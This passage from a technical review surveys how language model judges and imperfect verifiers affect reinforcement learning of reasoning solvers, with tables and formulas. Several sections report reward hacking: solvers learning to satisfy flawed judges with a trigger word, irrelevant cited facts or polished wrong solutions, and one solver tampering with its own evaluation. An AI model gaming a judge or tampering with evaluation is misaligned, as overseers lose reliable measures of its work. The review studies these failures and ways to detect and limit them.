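- The format is valid if the solution has the required layout and a prompted judge finds real mathematical working in it. Without this condition, the model could earn the reward for a wrong answer by leaving the answer out.

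If the trained judge gives solution C a rescaled score of 0.79 and the quality mark is 9 out of 12, the reward is about 1.77. Solution A earns at most 0.5 because its answer is right, and solution D earns −1 because it shows no working.

After ordinary reinforcement learning, Di and colleagues trained three solvers with DPO, using texts from the finished model as the rejected examples and each solver's own correct solutions as the preferred ones. The table gives plain averages over five mathematics tests and two science tests. These are higher than the averages printed in the paper, which are the sum of the seven scores divided by eight.

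| Training | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-3B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| Then DPO with ordinary wrong samples | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| Then DPO with PNS | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |
| Then imitating wrong traces | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |

PNS beat ordinary wrong samples for every solver, by 0.9 to 5.0 points. Much of this lead arose because DPO with ordinary wrong samples made the solvers worse. Compared with stopping after reinforcement learning, PNS added only 0.3 to 0.6 points, which could easily be noise.

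Di and colleagues report an average gain of 2.03% for Qwen2.5-7B over the model trained with reinforcement learning, but their results table shows a gain of 0.5 points. They did get a gain of about 2.0 points in another experiment, where they applied DPO with PNS directly to the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and raised its average from 40.3% to 42.3%.

That experiment also gives the best evidence that plausibility matters. With the full reward, the mathematics average rose from 33.3% to 34.5%. When the group removed the trained judge's score from the reward, DPO on the resulting samples lowered the average to 32.3%.

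However, a plausible wrong solution is not always close to a right one. When a language model sorted the errors by type, ordinary wrong samples mostly had faulty logic, while PNS more often used a false fact, theorem or definition within a coherent argument. Such a solution may convince a judge even if its approach is completely different from that of the right solution.

### Imitating wrong traces

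Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, found that training a model to imitate wrong solutions often helps it on subjects outside the training data. This is unexpected if wrong solutions are useful as texts to penalise, since imitating them should then do harm.

They collected Qwen3-8B's reasoning traces on mathematics problems and on questions from MMLU, which they treat as general reasoning. They then trained students on equal numbers of traces with right or wrong final answers, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The table shows results for students trained on MMLU. "General" is the average of three tests of general reasoning, including MMLU.

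| Student | Mathematics, right traces (%) | Mathematics, wrong traces (%) | General, right traces (%) | General, wrong traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.4 | 38.4 | 54.4 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.1 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.5 | 60.5 | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.8 | 65.7 | 77.4 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7 | 14.0 | 50.0 | 52.2 |

Qwen2.5-3B did better at mathematics after imitating wrong traces, but worse in the area it had trained on. The three-point gain in mathematics is fragile, because 2.5 points of it come from four extra correct answers on AMC, one of the four tests, which has only 40 problems. The two largest student models gained nothing in mathematics.

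Gains were much more consistent when the students trained on mathematics. After imitating wrong traces, all five scored 9.9 to 14.8 points higher on general reasoning. But many of those traces may not have been wrong. When the group used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the errors, it attributed 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematics cases to an incorrect reference answer or a failure to read Qwen3-8B's answer correctly. It attributed 2,024 of the 8,697 MMLU cases to the same problems. The large transfer from mathematics is therefore weak evidence about the effect of imitating faulty reasoning. The MMLU experiment is the better test, and its gains were smaller and less regular.

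The two sets of traces may also differ in ways other than correctness. Problems that Qwen3-8B gets wrong are probably harder on average, and a student could benefit from training on longer or more varied attempts at them.

#### Why a wrong trace can be worth imitating

Tian and colleagues' explanation is that many wrong traces consist largely of valid steps. One of their examples asks for a car's average speed from a graph of distance against time. The model misreads each grid line as 40 miles instead of 20. It then correctly treats the distances as cumulative, counts five hours, checks its total by adding up the hourly distances, and divides. Because of the misread scale, it answers 64 miles per hour instead of 32. A student model trained on this trace imitates many valid steps and one bad one.

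They also argue that wrong traces are more varied and so harder to memorise. In training, the loss on wrong traces fell more gradually, and students trained on them spread their probability over more next tokens. This would help explain why the benefit appears on unfamiliar subjects while accuracy on the training subject often falls.

Their method GLOW trains on both kinds of trace and gives more weight to those the student is slow to learn:

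$$w=\alpha\big(1-\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the fall in a trace's loss since the previous pass, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants (this $\beta$ is unrelated to DPO's). With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=12$, a trace whose loss has not changed gets a weight of 0.5, and one whose loss fell by 0.1 gets 0.23. Wrong traces tended to get the larger weights early in training. For Qwen2.5-3B trained on MMLU, GLOW scored 39.2% on mathematics and 53.7% on general reasoning, which kept the transfer and recovered most of the loss on the training subject.

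Imitating wrong traces does not help every solver. In the PNS table above, it lowered the average for all three solvers after reinforcement learning. Those solvers had already learned to reason through problems. Tian and colleagues started from models without that training, which could improve more by imitating any well-structured trace.

#### What this implies for penalties

Penalising the whole car trace would make the misreading less likely, but it would also make the correct count of hours, the check and the division less likely. A near miss contains more valid steps than other wrong solutions do, so it is better to penalise only its mistake than the whole solution.

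Pairing each near miss with a right solution that starts the same way, such as A for C, should reduce this harm, because the opening steps they share cancel out in DPO's loss. When no such solution exists, trainers can instead find the step where the near miss fails, or weaken the penalty on steps it shares with right solutions.

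## Training the solver on a judge's verdicts

When a solver trains on solutions labeled by a judge, it also learns the judge's errors. The harm depends on how hard the problems are for the solver and whether it can learn to write the kinds of solutions the judge overrates.

### Turning verdicts into rewards

A judge that accepts or rejects whole solutions can directly replace an answer check. The solver can imitate the accepted solutions, or it can train with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. In GRPO, an accepted solution gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0.

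If the judge gives numerical scores, GRPO needs no pass mark, because it compares each score with the group's average. *EAPO* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses that average to separate positive from negative examples in medical question answering, where many questions have no single right answer. If a judge gives four answers 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, so training reinforces the first two and penalises the others. In a group with an average above 0.7, the answer that scored 0.7 would be a negative example. Unless all the scores are equal, at least one is above average, so training reinforces a solution even when every solution in the group is wrong. With an accurate answer check, a group of wrong solutions would have no effect on training.

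A pairwise judge can also reward each solution by the share of the group's other solutions it beats. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that pairwise judging took about six times as long as scoring on the same hardware.

### How clean the accepted and rejected sets are

*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of noisy rewards, distinguishes two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a wrong solution that earns a reward, and a *false negative* is a right solution that doesn't. Suppose a judge gives the correct verdict on 90% of right solutions and 90% of wrong ones, and a solver writes 200 solutions to hard problems and 200 to easy ones.

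| | Hard problems (10 right, 190 wrong) | Easy problems (180 right, 20 wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 9 | 162 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 19 | 2 |
| Wrong solutions rejected | 171 | 18 |
| Right solutions rejected | 1 | 18 |
| Share of the accepted set that is right | 32% | 99% |
| Share of the rejected set that is wrong | 99% | 50% |

The judge is equally accurate in both columns. On the hard problems, two thirds of the accepted solutions are wrong, because even a 10% error rate on 190 wrong solutions produces more acceptances than there are right solutions. On the easy problems, half of the rejected solutions are right. In general, if a share $p$ of the solutions is right, and the judge accepts a share $a$ of the right ones and rejects a share $b$ of the wrong ones, then

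$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{ap}{ap+(1-b)(1-p)},\qquad P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{rejected})=\frac{b(1-p)}{b(1-p)+(1-a)p}.$$

A solver trained to imitate the accepted solutions to the hard problems would therefore learn mostly from mistakes. If accepted and rejected solutions were paired at random for DPO, 32% of pairs would have a right solution preferred over a wrong one. In another 67%, both solutions would be wrong, so training on them would still reinforce a mistake. Fewer than 1% of pairs would have a wrong solution preferred over a right one.

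Real judges tend to accept too many wrong solutions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a language model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of right ones. At those rates, only about 12% of the solutions accepted on the hard problems would be right, but 99% of the rejected ones would still be wrong. Judges can also be worse at recognising right solutions to hard problems. Another judge in the review rejected 49% of the right solutions to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Even if our 90% judge rejected half of the ten right solutions, 97% of the solutions it rejected would be wrong.

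The same arithmetic helps explain why a solver can learn from its own majority vote, where a solution earns a reward if its answer matches the most common one. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the majority answer was right for only 37% of problems at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Wrong answers to a hard problem tend to differ from one another, so even when the majority answer is wrong, most of them don't match it and correctly earn no reward.

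### Learning only from rejections

If a judge's rejections are reliable and its acceptances are not, a solver could learn from the rejections alone. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) calls a check *one-sided* when failing it is strong evidence of an error but passing it means only that the check found no fault. For the pens problem, a program could check whether the price is a multiple of £2. It would reject the wrong answer £7 but accept both the right answer, £8, and solution C's wrong answer, £12.

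Their method, NOPO, penalises rejected solutions and never directly reinforces accepted ones. For a rejected solution $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(y)=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+\rho(y)^{\beta}\big),$$

where $\rho(y)$ is the probability ratio from the DPO formula. Its push on the log-probability of $y$ has size $2\sigma(\beta\log\rho(y))$. This is 1 at the start, and with the paper's $\beta$ of 0.1 it falls to about 0.09 once the log-probability has dropped by 30. The penalty therefore fades as a mistake becomes unlikely.

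NOPO multiplies each penalty by the share of solutions in the group that the check accepted. If the check accepts 4 of 16 solutions, the other 12 get a quarter of the full penalty. If it accepts none, the group has no effect, because penalising one mistake could make another more likely. The accepted solutions may well be wrong, but they suggest that the solver has alternatives to its rejected attempts.

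Xu and colleagues tested this with unit tests, logic rules and a language model judge. The table shows how reliable each check was before training, and how many points higher Pass@16 was with NOPO than with GRPO. The solver was Qwen3-4B, and on OlympiadBench the same model also acted as the judge.

| Problems | Check | Rejected solutions that were wrong (%) | Accepted solutions that were wrong (%) | Wrong solutions caught (%) | NOPO's lead over GRPO |
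|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | A few public tests | 100 | 20.7 | 91.3 | +6.7 |
| TACO | A few public tests | 100 | 64.5 | 87.9 | +3.6 |
| ZebraLogic | Rules on format and allowed values | 100 | 73.0 | 34.8 | +5.0 |
| OlympiadBench | Language model judge | 95.8 | 46.3 | 12.5 | +0.9 |

NOPO barely helped when the judge was a language model, and with the 8-billion-parameter solver it did 0.5 points worse than GRPO. Under its prompt, the judge was to reject a solution only if it could name an error that changed the answer. The published rates imply that about half the solutions were right and that the judge rejected only about 0.5% of these, so its rejections were reliable. But it caught only one wrong solution in eight, which left the solver little to learn from. NOPO's good results therefore come from programmed checks and don't yet show that negative-only training works well with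 a judge.

The gains also depend on allowing many attempts. On CodeContests, GRPO solved 37.2% of problems with one attempt and NOPO solved 26.9%. With 512 attempts, NOPO solved 67.0%, compared with 48.5% for GRPO and 51.1% for the untrained solver. The solvers in the main tests trained on the same problems they were tested on, although without the true labels. In a fairer test, solvers trained on CodeContests attempted three other sets of coding problems. NOPO's average Pass@16 was 29.5%, compared with 23.3% for GRPO and 23.7% for the untrained solver.

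Zeng and colleagues compared training on positive and negative examples, with a judge supplying part of a numerical reward. On one of their two medical datasets, a solver trained only on above-average answers scored 0.783 with a language model judge, while one trained only on below-average answers scored 0.544. But the first solver's answers shared less wording with the reference answers (0.147 against 0.194). It may have learned to write better answers in different words, or just answers that judges like, and a judge's scores can't show which.

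### Random errors and errors a solver can exploit

Even when most accepted solutions are wrong, training can still improve the solver if the judge's errors are random. In the example above, a right solution earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1, on hard and easy problems alike. GRPO subtracts the group average, so right solutions still gain on average and wrong ones lose. Gupta and Joshi write the gap between the two as

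$$J=1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-},$$

where $\rho^{+}$ is the share of wrong solutions the judge accepts and $\rho^{-}$ is the share of right ones it rejects. Here $J$ is 0.8. In theory, learning slows as $J$ shrinks, stops at zero and goes in the wrong direction below zero. The type of error also matters. In coding experiments with $J$ at 0.3, solvers scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

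Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested the effect of random errors by reversing unit test results while a solver learned to write short programs. Reversing the results for 20% of groups of solutions lowered the score by less than one percentage point on average, although the true loss could be almost three points given the uncertainty. Reversing a group's results flips the sign of its advantages, so with 20% of groups reversed, the average update is still in the right direction and 60% as strong as normal. Reversing the results for 10% of individual solutions lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing them for 10% of whole groups lowered it only to 0.891.

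They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each result comes from a single run, and the judges differed in how often and where they erred.

Random errors are fairly harmless because the solver cannot learn to cause them. If a judge consistently accepts a certain kind of wrong solution, GRPO trains the solver to produce more of them. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular word. The solver learned to use the word, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was accurate. When the word worked only half the time, the solver did not learn to use it.

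*Over-optimisation* means training against a judge so long that its scores keep rising while true quality stalls or falls. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured it exactly in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a task where a program can compute the true quality of an explanation. A 4-billion-parameter model had to say which facts determined whether a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. One faulty verifier checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to cite more and more irrelevant facts. By the end, the verifier's score was 0.940, while true quality had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. When the reward was instead the true quality computed by the program, training raised true quality to 0.871.

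A comparable judge for the pens problem might accept any solution that contains 4 × 2 = 8. The solver could satisfy this judge by listing every possible calculation from the numbers in the question.

Before any training, Arunkumar and colleagues also measured how often each verifier ranked the worse of two explanations higher, and whether it tended to overrate or underrate explanations. These two measurements, with a short pilot run, predicted which kind of failure would follow. For the same rate of ranking errors, verifiers that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage in the original runs as those that underrated them. The faulty verifier did harm in all ten replication runs, but the amount varied, so the method predicts the type of failure better than its severity. A language model judge in the same experiment did no harm, which suggests that over-optimisation is not inevitable.

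Judges of mathematical reasoning have this problem too. *VeriGate* (2026) used a step judge's score as the only reward. The score rose quickly, while the share of correct final answers barely changed. In one example, the solver wrote a neatly structured solution that scored highly despite a fundamental error.

### The gold-standard judge experiment

Liu and colleagues tested over-optimisation with language model judges in detail. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open reasoning model, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to match it. Since gpt-oss-120b could grade any new output, they could check whether solvers trained on the smaller judges' scores were still improving by its grades.

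The standard used a scale of 0 to 9 to rate responses to a wide range of instructions, which gave about 164,000 training examples. The small judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some learned to output only the score. Others first learned to imitate the standard's written reasoning and scores, then were trained by reinforcement learning with a reward that fell with the square of the error. For example, a judge that predicted 7 when the standard gave 9 received a reward of $1-2^2/81$, or about 0.95.

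The group then used these judges to train three solvers with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They ran GRPO for up to 1,200 steps on 117,000 other instructions and used the standard to grade the solvers' responses to 1,000 more instructions.

All the solvers trained on score-only judges were over-optimised by the end. Most reached the maximum score of 9 with their own judge, while their scores from the standard rose at first and then fell. With larger judges, the scores from the standard peaked higher and fell later, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall. A penalty for drifting from the original solver did not prevent it either.

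Solvers trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also got high scores from the standard. Their scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. But these solvers had learned to produce outputs that several judges, including the standard, overrate, so their high scores were not evidence of better responses.

#### Why agreement did not predict the result

Before training the solvers, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge's scores agreed with the standard's on 738 test examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, and multiplied it by 100.

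| Judge | Agreement with the standard | Solvers' scores from the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, score only, with marking criteria from the standard | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

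The judge with the highest agreement still led to over-optimisation, while a 4-billion-parameter judge with lower agreement produced solvers that scored highly under the standard. The test examples were responses from a pool of other language models, written before the solvers trained against any judge. They included few, if any, of the outputs the solvers later learned to write.

Suppose a judge greatly overrates one output in a thousand. A test set of 738 outputs has a 48% chance of containing none of these, and one or two would hardly affect the average. But if a solver writes eight responses to each of the 117,000 training instructions, the judge will greatly overrate about 940 of them. Each will probably score above its group's average, so training will make such outputs more common.

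The reasoning judges' solvers may also have scored well with the standard because of how the judges were trained. The two successful judges in the table had learned to imitate the standard's reasoning, and may have copied its weaknesses as well as its strengths. A solver that learned to exploit one of these judges would then also get high scores from the standard. Reasoning judges trained without this imitation stage led to ordinary over-optimisation.

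This experiment used general requests rather than mathematics problems. On problems with numerical answers, checking the answer would expose many overrated solutions, so the results apply more directly to proofs and other work that can't be checked this way. Even there, it may be easier to show that a step is false than that an essay is poor, so solvers might find fewer outputs that the judge overrates.

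Some evidence from mathematics suggests that moderately good agreement with people is not enough for a judge used in training. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter solver on problems whose answers are matrices, equations and similar expressions. Judges compared each answer with a reference. The solver's average over several benchmarks rose from 13.3% to 31.8% with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, but fell to 9.5% with a smaller trained judge. On 168 disputed answers, gpt-oss-120b had agreed with people 95.2% of the time and the smaller judge 82.7%. Both recognised over 90% of the right answers, but 17% of the answers that the smaller judge accepted were wrong, compared with 3% for gpt-oss-120b. This fits the pattern that false positives do more harm than false negatives. When the training problems had mostly simple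 numerical answers, the choice of judge changed the result by less than a point.

### Retraining the judge

A judge can learn about a solver's new mistakes if it keeps training on the solver's new outputs, as in DeepSeekMath-V2. Aggarwal and colleagues tested part of this idea on mathematics and physics problems. They trained a judge on outputs from the solver it would grade, then used its comparisons to train the solver. This worked better than using a judge trained on other models' outputs or prompting the larger gpt-oss-120b to judge. Because they trained the judge before the solver, the experiment supports matching a judge to its solver more than it supports retraining the judge repeatedly.

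*V1* (2026) trains the solver and the judge together, so the judge always learns from the solver's current outputs. This creates a new risk, because the judge earns rewards for correct verdicts and empty solutions are the easiest to judge. The solver could end up writing nothing while the judge correctly marks each empty solution wrong. To prevent this, *V1* trains the judge only on pairs of solutions in which at least one is correct.

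Retraining a judge can also repair a known weakness. In experiments by Gupta and Joshi, several solvers, including some training on MATH, collapsed after finding outputs that judges wrongly accepted. Training the judges to reject such text cut the average number of false positives during solver training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen on two datasets. But a new search found other text that the improved judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

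These methods need a trustworthy source of labels for the new outputs. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses human demonstrations instead. Its learned reward depends partly on how well a second model, trained alongside the solver, can tell the solver's outputs from the demonstrations. In a test on an arithmetic task where the solver could tamper with its own evaluation, tampering appeared around step 30 and then fell to nearly zero, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained it. This is probably because once tampering became common, the second model could use it to identify the solver's outputs. The authors caution that the method will not always prevent tampering.

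### Combining judges and checks

Several judges with different blind spots would be harder for a solver to satisfy than one. Liu and colleagues suggested using multiple judges but did not test the idea. Gupta and Joshi found two methods for combining judges whose errors overlap. One beat majority voting on most benchmarks, and the other recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to the judges' shared errors. Neither study used its method to train a solver.

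On reasoning tasks, there is better evidence for combining a judge with an answer check. *VeriGate* rewards right final answers and uses the step judge only when every solution in a group fails the answer check. In its mathematics experiments, the judge's score and the share of right answers rose together. The method needs a reference answer, and it still rewards solution B, which passes the answer check.

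A formal checker such as Lean can also filter the solver's training labels. In another experiment covered by Gupta and Joshi, the solver's majority answer became the label only if Lean accepted a proof of it. Averaged over nine benchmarks, this worked about as well as training on the true answers (35.4 against 35.6 for one model). The method applies only to problems that can be translated into Lean.

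### Stopping early

Over-optimised solvers often improve before they get worse, so stopping training at the right time can preserve the gain. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained solvers on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and gpt-oss-120b as a strong one, and had a panel of other models check the results. The weak judge's solver peaked at 0.293 at step 200, while the strong judge's solver was still improving when training ended, at 0.316. Stopping early would have limited the damage from the weak judge, but would not have matched the strong judge's result.

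The training judge's own scores cannot show when to stop, because they keep rising. When one solver trained on its own majority vote, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the average reward went up. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics run in which a trained judge's scores stopped tracking true accuracy at around step 450. The weak medical judge's peak came much earlier, so there is no standard safe number of steps.

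Xu and colleagues did stop training early for code, logic and mathematics. They monitored the solver's entropy and kept the last checkpoint before entropy began to grow out of control. This guards against unstable training, but a solver can learn to exploit a judge while its own entropy looks normal. They did not compare this stopping rule with others.

### Keeping a trusted sample

Labels that don't come from the judge can show when its scores have stopped tracking quality. They can also show how often the judge makes each kind of error, which makes it possible to correct the rewards. In one set of mathematics experiments, researchers estimated the error rates of reward models from a small labelled set and used them to correct the GRPO updates, which raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points. The correction assumes that the judge is equally likely to misjudge any right solution, and equally likely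 to misjudge any wrong one. It failed when the wrong labels followed the solver's own typical mistakes, and nobody has tested it against errors that a solver can exploit.

Another option is to use the trusted labels directly as rewards. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) does this in a small language experiment, where a verifier checks only the last part of each answer and correctness labels reach the solver only through audits of that verifier. In arithmetic experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, some solvers that would otherwise have stalled kept improving when true rewards were used every tenth step. Preventing a complete collapse required true rewards every second step, and even then the solver kept producing the text that fooled the checker.

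A small number of labels can help more when researchers deliberately choose which problems to label. For solvers trained on their own majority vote, true labels on a deliberately chosen 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but labels on a random 20% did not.

In the arithmetic experiments, a program could supply as many true labels as the researchers wanted. For proofs, people would have to write the labels, and they could not grade hundreds of solutions at every second training step. A human-labelled sample is more practical for checking the judge and deciding when to stop the run or retrain the judge. The sample has to be recent because the judge's accuracy can change as the solver improves. One judge in Gupta and Joshi's review rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong solutions but only 17% of a strong one's.
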